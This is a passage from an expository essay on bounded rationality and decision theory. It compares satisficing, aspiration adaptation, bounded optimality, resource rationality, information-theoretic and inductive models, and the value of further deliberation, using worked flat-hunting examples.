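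Suppose a renter has to sign for a flat by Friday evening and can view one flat each evening from Monday. Each flat is equally likely to be worth any value from 0 to 100 points to the renter, and each viewing subtracts 2 points for effort. Flats stay available until the deadline. If none has met the renter's standard by then, the renter takes the best one seen.

| Search rule | Average value of the flat | Average number of viewings | Value minus effort |
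|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first flat | 50.0 | 1 | 48.0 |
| Take the first flat worth at least 70 | 80.5 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| Take the first flat worth at least 80 | 82.4 | 3.4 | 75.6 |
| View all five and take the best | 83.3 | 5 | 73.3 |

### Satisficing

The two rules in the middle of the table are examples of satisficing, the method Simon proposed. The standard, here 70 or 80 points, is the renter's aspiration level.

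Simon anticipated the objection that satisficing is just maximization with the cost of searching included. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that the two differ in their reasons for stopping. If flats' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the best one so far is worth b, one more viewing adds (100 − b)²/200 on average. If each viewing costs 2, the expected gain equals the cost when b is 80. Two renters could both take a flat worth 80, one maximizing because another viewing would add no more than it costs, and the other satisficing because 80 is good enough.

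Aspiration levels can change during a search. Schmidtz describes a buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes and concludes that the original standard was too low. Another buyer plans to look for a month and take the best house, but after two disappointing weeks settles for one that meets a much lower standard. Adjusting the standard can be the optimal policy, as it is for Simon's house seller. If a refused flat goes to someone else at once, and we ignore the cost of viewing, the renter should insist on about 74 points on Monday, 70 on Tuesday, 63 on Wednesday and 50 on Thursday, and accept anything on Friday.

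One objection to satisficing is that it seems irrational to take an option while believing that a better one is within reach. Schmidtz agrees that this is hard to justify when all the options are already available. He defends satisficing by arguing that people have many goals, and that trying to do as well as possible on one can take too much from the others. Someone who wants their life as a whole to go well may therefore settle for a satisfactory house or toothpaste. This argument justifies satisficing on small matters by appeal to maximizing on a large one. It also leaves open where the standard should come from, which matters because a renter who settles for 50 ends up with only 70.1 points after effort.

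### Aspiration adaptation

The economist Reinhard Selten went further and removed the utility function. In the theory he developed with Heinz Sauermann in 1962, the agent has several goals and no rate at which it would trade one for another. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten 2011) describes the procedure. The agent sets an aspiration level for each goal on a scale with a limited number of steps, and ranks the goals by urgency. It then checks whether any plan meets all the levels.

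- If a plan does, the agent tries to raise the level of the most urgent goal by one step. If that isn't feasible, it tries the next most urgent.
- If no plan does, the agent lowers the level of one particular goal, the retreat variable, until the combination becomes feasible.
- When the levels are feasible and the agent can't raise any of them, it stops and carries out the plan.

Suppose the renter starts by asking for 40 square metres and a commute of at most 40 minutes, and the commute is more urgent. The letting agency has such a flat, so the renter asks for 30 minutes. That is feasible too, but 20 minutes isn't. The renter then asks for 50 square metres, which is feasible, and 60, which isn't, and so takes the flat with 50 square metres and a 30-minute commute. If space had been more urgent, the search might have ended at 60 square metres and 40 minutes, but the renter never considers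 which of these flats is better.

Selten described bounded rationality as being about "non-optimal procedures of finding decisions" and insisted that it isn't optimization under constraints. *Bounded Rationality*, a book he edited with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, takes the same position. Even the effort of deciding needn't be weighed against the benefits of a better decision. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten 1996) discusses treating the resources used in deciding as further goal variables, so a renter could set an aspiration level for the number of evenings spent looking.

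His argument for abandoning optimization was that people cannot make their judgements of probability and preference consistent, because checking consistency is an NP-complete task. This conclusion is too strong, because it depends on P and NP being different and concerns the worst case for large sets of judgements. It doesn't show that someone comparing five flats must be inconsistent. The argument from incomparable goals is better. If the renter really has no rate of exchange between space and commuting time, the renter has no total to maximize.

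A critic can object that the agent may stop at a plan it likes less than another, because the result depends on the starting point and the order of urgency. But liking one plan less than another requires a trade-off between the goals, which this agent doesn't have. This reply works only for agents whose goals are incomparable. Someone who would gladly give up ten square metres to save ten minutes loses something by never considering the exchange.

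Selten tested the theory in an experiment. Participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods and earned money in proportion to total profit. They knew which variables influenced which, but not by how much. They could choose short-term goals, such as current profit or brand awareness, and a computer told them whether their aspiration levels were feasible. In 92% of periods they pursued several goals at once. They mostly changed one aspiration level at a time, as the theory predicts. Those who more often chose goals that covered profit, product quality and advertising tended to earn more. The best participant earned over 94% of the maximum.

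Another experiment put participants in charge of a financial institution that faced rare crises. Those who set their investments directly took more and more risk while nothing went wrong. Those who set goals, including how high a default rate the institution should survive, increased their risk less.

These results show that people can use the method and that it can work well. But the computer supplied correct information about feasibility, which a real manager would have to discover. The monopoly experiment also judged success by total profit, a fixed objective function. The participants' short-term goals substituted for an objective they couldn't maximize directly, much like the internal rewards of the simulated bird.

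### Bounded optimality

Computer scientists who design agents usually want to know how to do as well as possible, which satisficing doesn't tell them. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian complained that Simon's work on satisficing had produced no general framework for designing bounded agents. They proposed applying the word "optimal" to the agent's program instead of its acts.

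A perfectly rational agent picks the best act at every instant, which is impossible if finding that act takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the act that would have been best when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take 10^50 times too long. An agent with metalevel rationality picks the best combination of computation and act for each decision, but picking the computation also takes computing, which could lead to a regress. The standard of bounded optimality avoids these problems by comparing only programs that the agent's machine can run.

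Let M be the machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, and **E** the set of environments that the agent might face, each with a probability p(E). The value of a program l is

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(the history that l produces when it runs on M in E)

and the bounded-optimal program is the one in L(M) with the highest value. U is the objective function, which the program need not contain. Time limits come in automatically, because a program that thinks for too long produces a worse history. In a tournament, for instance, a chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out loses the game. The number of candidates is finite but enormous: a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 10^20,000,000 different programs.

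The best program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose the renter can apply only one fixed standard, can't remember how the refused flats compared, and takes the last flat if none meets the standard. The best standard for this renter is about 64, which yields 71.7 points after subtracting effort. A standard of 80, copied from someone with a better memory, would yield only 66.9 because the forgetful renter would more often end up with a poor flat on Friday.

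Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best for a simple kind of agent. The agent has a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time t and a quality q, the expected utility of the act it recommends. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each unit of time reduces utility by c, it runs the procedure with the highest q − ct.

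In the flat example, suppose each procedure commits the agent to viewing k flats and taking the best, which gives an average value of 100k/(k + 1). With a Friday deadline, viewing five flats is best, whether or not we count the effort of 2 points per viewing. Without the deadline, viewing six is best if we count effort. Both do worse than taking the first flat worth at least 80, but that rule isn't one of these procedures, and a program can be bounded-optimal only relative to the alternatives the machine allows.

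### Sorting mail against an uncertain deadline

If the agent doesn't know when the deadline will come, it may do better to run several procedures in turn. Suppose it has procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds. When the deadline arrives, the agent acts on the best procedure that has finished. Running only the 7-second procedure is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes in time only 30% of the time. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. (Running the 5-second one alone is worth the same.)

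Russell and Subramanian applied this to a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has dealt with the current one, the machine jams. They assumed 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for one second and 99% for five. Letters arrived at random intervals, and a signal warned the machine when a new one was coming. The machine could always send a letter to a reject bin instantly.

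They used dynamic programming to find the best sequence of networks. Fast networks ran before slower ones, so the machine usually had some answer ready. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better. This advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. It required no extra computing power but depended on knowing the speed and accuracy of every network and the distribution of arrival times.

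An agent can learn some of its decision procedures and the estimates of their quality. Russell and Subramanian showed that if every learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and every estimate of quality is within ε′ of the truth, the resulting program loses at most ε + 2ε′. The estimation error counts twice because the agent may overrate the sequence of procedures it chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen, which is the same problem as the optimizer's curse.

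### Programs that only need a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly different computer may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser version, modelled on the way complexity theory ignores constant factors. Write V*(l, M, n) for the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Then l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

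V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, on hard enough problems the program would match any rival if it had a machine that was faster by a fixed factor.

This lets a designer build one program for many kinds of deadline by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on seconds one after another. With the three procedures above, the program runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, this sequence produces an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine produces answers of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. The universal program on the faster machine is therefore at least as good whenever the deadline falls, although its designer didn't know the distribution of deadlines.

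The main objection to bounded optimality is that the best program may be as hard to find as the best act, so the standard only moves the problem from the agent to its designer. Russell and Subramanian concede that they built only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve in larger sets of programs. They reply that some program must be the best one the machine can run, whereas no program may satisfy the older standards. A designer can also spend a long time on a search that would be useless to an agent with seconds to spare. This is a good reply for a mail sorter that will handle millions of letters, but it is less help to a renter who has to design their own search by Monday.

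### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have adapted the same idea to study people. In the approach that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call resource-rational analysis, a researcher specifies what a person is trying to achieve, which mental operations are available and what they cost. The researcher then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. A strategy h is resource-rational if, among the strategies available, it maximizes

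expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of the computation that h uses

In the flat example, if we treat each viewing as a computation, the resource-rational strategy is to stop at the first flat worth at least 80. Resource rationality counts the penalty for thinking as a separate term, whereas in bounded optimality that penalty affects the score through the history the program produces.

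*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) used this method to derive heuristics, simple strategies that ignore some of the available information. In the paper's task, a person chooses among six gambles. One of four outcomes will occur, with known probabilities, and each gamble pays a different amount under each outcome. The 24 payoffs are hidden, and the person pays a fee for each one they click to reveal. Researchers can therefore observe part of the person's strategy and measure what it costs.

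The researchers treated the choice of clicks as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs. At each step the agent either pays to reveal another payoff or stops and takes the gamble that looks best. The process was too complex for standard methods, so they used their own learning algorithm to find an approximately optimal strategy for each of 50 versions of the task. The versions differed in the size of the payoffs, the fee per click and how unequal the probabilities were. The researchers also gave the task to 2,368 people, about 47 for each version, who played 20 rounds each.

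When the researchers grouped similar sequences of clicks, they found two strategies that psychologists already knew. One, Take-The-Best, is to look only at what each gamble pays under the most probable outcome. The other is to look at nearly everything and compute expected payoffs. They also found two that earlier research had missed. The first is to look at payoffs under the most probable outcome and stop as soon as one is high enough. A renter who did this would check only the commute and take the first flat where it was short enough. The second is to start the same way and then check the most promising gambles under the second most probable outcome.

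People used all four strategies and mostly adapted them to the task as the model predicted. When the stakes were higher, they relied less on the most frugal strategy and more on the one with the extra check. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, they used Take-The-Best more often. But they generally gathered too little information. When the outcomes had similar probabilities, they often picked a gamble at random without looking at any payoffs, which the model never did.

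Critics worry that this kind of explanation can make any behaviour look rational, since a researcher can always assume that thinking took enough effort to justify it. Krueger and colleagues partly answer this objection by setting the fees themselves and deriving the strategies from the task, so their predictions could fail, and some did. But the fees cover only the clicks. Reading a payoff, remembering it and working out an average also take effort, so someone who seems to gather too little information may be saving effort that the model left out. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people adjust their strategies sensibly, but weaker evidence about how far they fall short of the best use of their minds.

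The results also narrow the gap between satisficing and maximizing, because stopping at a good-enough payoff was part of the best strategy in many versions of the task. Selten could accept this and still deny that people optimize, since deriving these strategies took a specialized algorithm, while people presumably picked them up by habit or experience.

### Paying for information

A resource-rational analysis needs a list of mental operations and their costs. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, replace the list with a single general measure. Before deliberating, the agent has a default policy Q, which gives the probability that it would choose each act x out of habit or prior knowledge. Deliberation changes this to a new policy P. The agent chooses P to maximize

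Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) × Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probability distributions P and Q differ, which is zero when they are the same. The number β determines how heavily the agent is penalized for departing from its default.

To find the best policy, we set the derivative with respect to each P(x) equal to the same constant, because the probabilities must add up to 1:

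U(x) − (1/β) × (ln[P(x)/Q(x)] + 1) = constant

The solution P(x) is proportional to Q(x) × exp(βU(x)). Suppose the renter has β = 2 and is choosing between two flats with utilities of 1 and 0, each equally likely to be picked by default. The weights are then e² ≈ 7.39 and 1, so the renter chooses the better flat 7.39/8.39 ≈ 88% of the time.

| Policy | Expected utility | Cost of information | Difference |
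|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Choose the better flat 88% of the time | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Always choose the better flat | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

When β is 0, the agent sticks to its default, and as β grows, its behavior approaches ordinary maximization. A good default also makes the agent more likely to choose well. If a friend's advice had already made the renter 90% likely to pick the better flat, the same β would raise this to 98.5%.

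The agent doesn't need to calculate these probabilities. It can draw an option at random from Q and accept it with probability exp(β(U − 1)), where 1 is the highest possible utility, and draw again if it rejects the option. If it can draw the same option more than once, this gives exactly the probabilities in the formula. Each time the renter with two flats draws the better one, he accepts it, and each time he draws the worse one, he accepts it with probability 13.5%.

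When an agent inspects options in random order, the number of options hardly affects the effort required, provided that good ones are equally common. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that the number the agent had to inspect was roughly proportional to β. The agent can also inspect many options in parallel, and the random order prevents anyone from tricking it by putting the bad ones first.

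One objection is that divergence may not measure the resource the agent is short of. Suppose the renter has no deadline, flat values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and β = 5. On average, the random rule then leads to five viewings and a flat worth about 81 of the original 100 points. Taking the first flat worth at least 80 points also leads to five viewings on average, but the flat is worth 90 on average. The formula still ranks the random rule higher, because its divergence from the default is 0.65, compared with 1.61 for the cut-off rule.

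The defence is that the formula describes a limit on how much information about utilities can affect the choice, and that gradual preferences are best under that limit. This may suit an agent whose judgements are inherently noisy. It doesn't suit a renter who is short of evenings, because the formula penalizes the use of information rather than time. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what the quantities in the theory mean, and give this as part of the reason the approach isn't more widely used.

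### Learning without knowing what follows from what

All the calculations above assume that someone can work out what the available information implies. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a theory for agents that can't. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. An ideally coherent Bayesian agent would already know the digit, so the only guidance from Bayesian decision theory is to calculate it and choose accordingly, which no one can do. If such digits are as unpredictable as coin tosses for any feasible computation, the sensible choice is 0.6.

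Knowing everything can lead to contradiction. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and another pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew in advance which option it would take would find the other more valuable, so it could not choose optimally.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all rules that a computer can run within a certain time. A hypothesis recommends an option in each decision and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

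- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the average of the agent's estimates is no higher than the average of its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its advice, and over these tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

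A series of bets on remote digits of π shows how the conditions work together. In each round, the agent can take a known amount x or bet on the next digit in the series. One hypothesis recommends taking x and promises x. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, and its estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays more than promised on average, so the agent's estimate must also approach or exceed 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn the larger of x and 1/2 on average. It therefore has to bet when x is below 1/2 and take x when it is above, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

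An agent can meet these conditions by holding an auction among the hypotheses before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which adds up to an infinite amount over time, so the agent never stops testing it. The total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards zero, and so does the reward lost per round to this testing. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount is not enough.

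The theory doesn't help someone choosing a single flat, but it could apply to a relocation agent who finds flats for new clients every week, under the conditions in the opening example. One hypothesis might pair the standard of 80 with an estimate of 75 points after effort. Because the rule yields 75.6 on average, the agent can't keep rejecting it and must eventually average at least 75, either by following the rule or by using another method that does as well.

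The main weakness of this standard is the word "eventually", because an agent can meet both conditions and still choose badly for the first million decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. They reply that no theory could say how best to use a given amount of computing on every possible problem, and that their agents can be constructed in general, whereas bounded-optimal ones usually can't. But there is a large gap between guaranteeing the best use of computing on every problem, which is impossible, and giving a guarantee with no time limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes a similar limitation in an earlier theory that inspired this one, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical claims but doesn't estimate how much computation a reasoner will need.

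### What each standard keeps of the utility function

| Standard | What it maximizes | Role of the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Nothing | Shows whether an option is good enough |
| Aspiration adaptation | Nothing | None |
| Bounded optimality | The value of the agent's program | Judges the program from outside |
| Resource rationality | Expected utility minus the cost of computation | Must share a scale with that cost |
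| Information-theoretic model | Expected utility minus a charge for leaving the default | Determines how often the agent chooses each act |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Nothing directly, but long-run rewards must match promises that prove reliable | Appears only as rewards the agent has received |

Of these standards, bounded optimality departs least from utility maximization. It keeps the same objective function but applies it to programs instead of acts. It doesn't restrict how a program works internally, so the best available program could be the greedy rule in Camara's trilemma, which fits no single utility function, or a program that acts on an internal reward for variety.

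The scale of the utilities matters in resource rationality and the information-theoretic model, unlike in orthodox theory, where doubling every utility changes nothing. In the information-theoretic model, doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β, so the renter with two flats would choose the better one 98% of the time instead of 88%. For a resource-rational agent, it makes the effort of thinking matter less relative to the outcome. Both standards therefore depend on how much utility a unit of effort or information is worth, which the representation theorems don't supply.

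Satisficing requires much less information. The renter only has to recognize a flat worth at least 70, and whether a worse one is worth 20 or 60 matters only if the search fails. The drawback is that the renter can't tell how much a different standard would have gained.

Only aspiration adaptation works for a renter who hasn't decided how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth. The other standards allow for an agent that can't find the highest-scoring flat, but they assume that each flat already has a single score, or at least that there is a single judgement of whether it is good enough.

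## How long to deliberate before acting

A renter who takes the first flat worth 80 points stops because the average gain from another viewing would not justify the time and effort. An agent can decide when to stop deliberating in the same way. Deliberation here means any computation the agent does before acting in order to choose better. The agent needs a rough estimate of the value of another step of thought, and most accounts start from a theorem about the value of information.

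### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) credits Janina Hosiasson with proving the central result earlier, in 1931, and *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version.

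Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or first learn which of several results e is true. An act's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each result, weighted by the probabilities of the results. The two plans are therefore worth

choose now: max over acts of [Σ P(e) × EU(act given e)]

learn first: Σ P(e) × [max over acts of EU(act given e)]

Given any result, the best act is worth at least as much as the act the agent would have chosen without looking. Every term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term for that act, so learning first is at least as good as acting without looking. It is strictly better if some possible result would give the agent a reason to switch.

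In the umbrella example, on the first set of numbers, taking the umbrella is worth 5. With a perfect forecast, the walker would take the umbrella 60% of the time, getting 5, and leave it 40% of the time, getting 10. This averages 7, so the forecast is worth 2. A forecast that is right 80% of the time, on both wet and dry days, is worth 1. One that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the walker should take the umbrella even when it predicts a dry day.

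Skyrms sets out the conditions for the proof. The information must be free, and getting it must not change the acts or the state of the world. As an example of a test that does change the state, Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will draw the right conclusion from what it learns and then pick the best act.

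In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz argues that the theorem is false as usually stated. Suppose you would rather read a crime novel than a biography because you enjoy the suspense. If you learn who the villain is, you will prefer the biography, so you are better off choosing without knowing. A defender of the theorem can reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different act, so the case violates one of the theorem's conditions. This reply saves the theorem only by excluding cases in which knowing something changes what the options are worth.

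Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to dismiss. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw this offers you a note naming the box, and you are 90% sure that the note is right. If you don't read it, you can expect to win the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it and win only 90% of the time.

Whether the theorem holds also depends on the agent's theory of choice. In Jeffrey's theory, an act's value depends partly on what the act is evidence of, and agents who follow it sometimes refuse free information. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if a good predictor expected you to leave a visible $1,000 behind. If you could look inside first, you would take the $1,000 whatever you saw. Agreeing to look is therefore a sign that the box is empty,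 so an agent who follows Jeffrey's theory refuses to look.

### The value of computation

Most decisions don't involve someone predicting the agent's choice or an experience that information would spoil, and in these the agent can use the same arithmetic to value further thinking. Suppose act A is worth 10. Act B is worth 8 on the agent's present beliefs, but a calculation would show it to be worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability. An agent that chooses now takes A and gets 10. An agent that calculates first takes B if it turns out to be worth 14, and A otherwise, for an expected value of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. The calculation raises the expected value by 2, so it is worth doing if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 2.

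The gain depends on what the calculation might show. In each row below, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 on average.

| What the calculation might show B to be worth | Expected value after calculating | Gain before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 or 5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 14 or 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 or −4 | 15 | 5 |

The agent would learn something about B from the calculation in the top row, but the calculation is worthless for this decision because the agent would take A either way.

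The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used this idea to control how programs search. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final choice from one more step of deliberation, minus the cost of that step. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives a formula for the improvement when the step concerns an act other than the current favourite. If α is the value of the favourite and p(x) is the probability density of the other act's estimated value after the step, then

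expected improvement = ∫ p(x) × (x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

If the new estimate of action B is below α, the estimated value of the agent's favourite action, it adds nothing to the expected improvement because the agent would keep its favourite. When α is 10 and B's new estimate follows a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 6, the expected improvement is about 1.5. With a standard deviation of 2, it is only about 0.17. Thinking more about the favourite can be just as useful, because it may turn out to be worse than the runner-up.

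Under the resulting stopping rule, the agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then takes the act that looks best.

Russell tested the rule on the board game Othello, against a standard method called alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips only positions that cannot affect the result. Both programs judged positions the same way. When alpha-beta looked two moves ahead, each program won eight games, but alpha-beta examined 44,866 positions and Russell's program examined 9,280. When alpha-beta looked six moves ahead, it lost six games to two and examined about 60 times as many positions as Russell's program. Eight games are too few to establish which program was stronger, and the count of positions leaves out the work of deciding which ones to examine. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest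 that most of alpha-beta's search had little chance of changing its move.

### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

Russell's program valued each step as though the agent would act immediately after it, which kept the calculations manageable. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call this the single-step assumption and show that it is "untenable in general". Suppose the calculation that determines whether B is worth 14 or 2 has two halves, each costing 0.5, and neither is informative without the other. Doing both raises the expected value by 2 for a cost of 1. But an agent that looks only one step ahead sees a cost of 0.5 and no gain, so it never starts.

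Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, avoid the assumption by treating the choice of computations as a decision problem of its own. It is a Markov decision process in which the state is the list of results so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, which costs c and adds a result to the list, or it can stop and take the act that looks best. The value of a policy is

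expected utility of the act finally chosen − c × expected number of computations

Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule never continues deliberating when the best policy would stop. The rule may stop too soon, but stopping is the best choice if the rule would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to.

One model shows how much utility an agent can lose by following the one-step rule. The agent chooses between an act that succeeds half the time and an act with an unknown success rate, where every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A success adds 1 to the agent's utility. The agent can simulate the unknown act, and each simulation subtracts 0.001. After s successes in n simulations, it estimates the success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2).

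The first simulation moves the estimate to 2/3 or 1/3, with equal chance. The agent takes the unknown act if the estimate is 2/3 and the familiar act if it is 1/3, which raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.583. The one-step rule then stops, because no single further result would give the agent a reason to switch acts. A second simulation would move the estimate to 3/4 or 1/2 if the first succeeded, and to 1/2 or 1/4 if it failed. After subtracting the utility used up by simulating, this agent has an expected value of 0.582, compared with 0.604 for an agent that always runs ten simulations.

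Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy in this model never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 here. For decisions in general, the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation. If learning everything about A and B would raise the agent's expected utility by 2, and each step costs 0.25, the best policy takes at most eight steps on average.

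That limit applies only to the average. Suppose the unknown success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal chance, and each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.005. The agent's beliefs then depend only on the difference between the numbers of successes and failures. The best policy is to continue until the difference reaches two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of leaving the agent where it began (the paper gives 1/3). The agent should then continue, because its prospects are the same as before and it can't recover the utility it has already lost. In rare cases this happens so many times that the simulations reduce utility by more than the decision was worth.

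An agent also can't rank computations by looking only at the acts they concern. In another example, act 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, act 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and act 3 has a known value. Finding out the value of act 1 or act 2 lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. If act 3 is worth −1, the agent should investigate act 1, because act 2 is the favourite and beats act 3 at either of its possible values. If act 3 is worth 1, the agent should investigate act 2, which could turn out to be worth 1.75.

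Programs that play the board game Go once used methods designed for gambling on slot machines to choose which moves to simulate. These methods avoid options that look poor, because playing a bad slot machine loses money. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and the methods have no rule for when to stop simulating and make a move. Hay and colleagues designed rules for the problem the programs faced, and these did better both in Go and in simple one-off choices.

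Finding the best policy for choosing computations takes computation too, so in practice programs rely on approximations such as the one-step rule.

### From information to computation

Good's theorem doesn't obviously support any of this. Its proof assumes an ideally coherent agent, which already knows the result of every calculation. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that values B at 8 and expects a calculation to change that value.

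Skyrms shows that the theorem survives if we assume much less about where new beliefs come from. The agent needs probabilities about what its own probabilities will be after it has thought, and these must satisfy a condition that Skyrms calls M:

P(q, given that my final probabilities will be p\*) = p\*(q)

In other words, the agent trusts the beliefs it will arrive at. If it supposes that thinking will leave it 90% sure of rain, then on that supposition it is already 90% sure of rain. Its present probability for anything is therefore the average of the probabilities it might end up with. The rest of the proof is the same as before, since the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima. As Skyrms points out, thinking can have a positive value only if its result is uncertain beforehand.

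Condition M can fail. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, and he did not trust that future belief, so he had himself tied to the mast. Ordinary calculation can also mislead. Suppose a calculation rates B at 14 or 2 with equal chance, but these estimates are too extreme, and B is really worth 9 on average when rated at 14 and 7 when rated at 2. An agent that believes the result takes B half the time and A, which is worth 10, the other half, so it gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.5 on average. Without calculating, it would have taken A and got 10, so it is worse off even if the calculation took no time or effort. Shrinking the estimates to 9 and 7 would restore condition M. The agent would then take A every time, and the calculation would make no difference.

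Pettigrew takes a different route, which the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967. An agent can treat even a logical impossibility as possible until the agent has ruled it out. Suppose a student wants to know whether the formula "if p, then if q then p" is true in every case. Its truth table has four rows, so the final column might come out in 16 ways. Only one of these is really possible, but the student doesn't know which, and gives each a probability of 1/16. Working out the first row rules out half of them. The student's probability that the formula is always true rises to 1/8, then to 1/4, 1/2 and 1 as the remaining rows come out true.

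Calculation now works like gathering evidence, and Good's theorem applies to it. Suppose someone offers the student a bet that wins £10 if the formula is always true and loses £1 if it isn't. At the start, the bet has a negative expected value. A student who fills in the table first will accept only if the formula is always true, so filling it in is worth 1/16 × £10, or about 63p. The same framework lets an agent compare the value of thinking with the value of gathering more evidence. In Pettigrew's example, a glazier counting the windows of a skyscraper overhears a stranger describe numbness in the face and blurred vision. She should stop counting and work out what the symptoms mean, because that matters more than the number of windows.

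Pettigrew argues that it can be rational to doubt a logical truth. He points out that nobody would call you irrational for not knowing that Cary Grant and Archibald Leach were the same man, even though they could not have been different people. Mathematical truths also have to be discovered, and a finite agent can't discover them all.

This reply is convincing, but the framework requires a lot of a bounded agent. The student could have started with different probabilities for the 16 columns, which would have made the calculation seem worth more or less than 63p. The agent must also keep a weight for every combination of truth and falsehood, now including the impossible ones, and adjust the weights correctly each time it rules some out. Skyrms and Pettigrew therefore explain why thinking can be worth something to an agent that doesn't know everything, but they don't give that agent a way to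 find out how much with little computation.

Skyrms warns that applying the theorem repeatedly could keep an agent from ever acting. This would happen if free information were always available, the agent could always put off its decision, and it never turned information down. Each delay would look harmless, but the theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, and this agent never chooses. Deliberation can also go on forever when thinking generates its own evidence. Suppose a demon that is good at predicting you has put $1,000 in box A if it expected you to take box B, and $1,100 in box B if it expected you to take box A. Whenever you are about to take one box, you have reason to prefer the other. If such thoughts might leave you with no box at all, it can be better to take one at once. An agent therefore has to judge its way of deliberating as a whole, and one way to make sure deliberation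 ends is to set a time limit with a default choice.

### When more computation makes the choice worse

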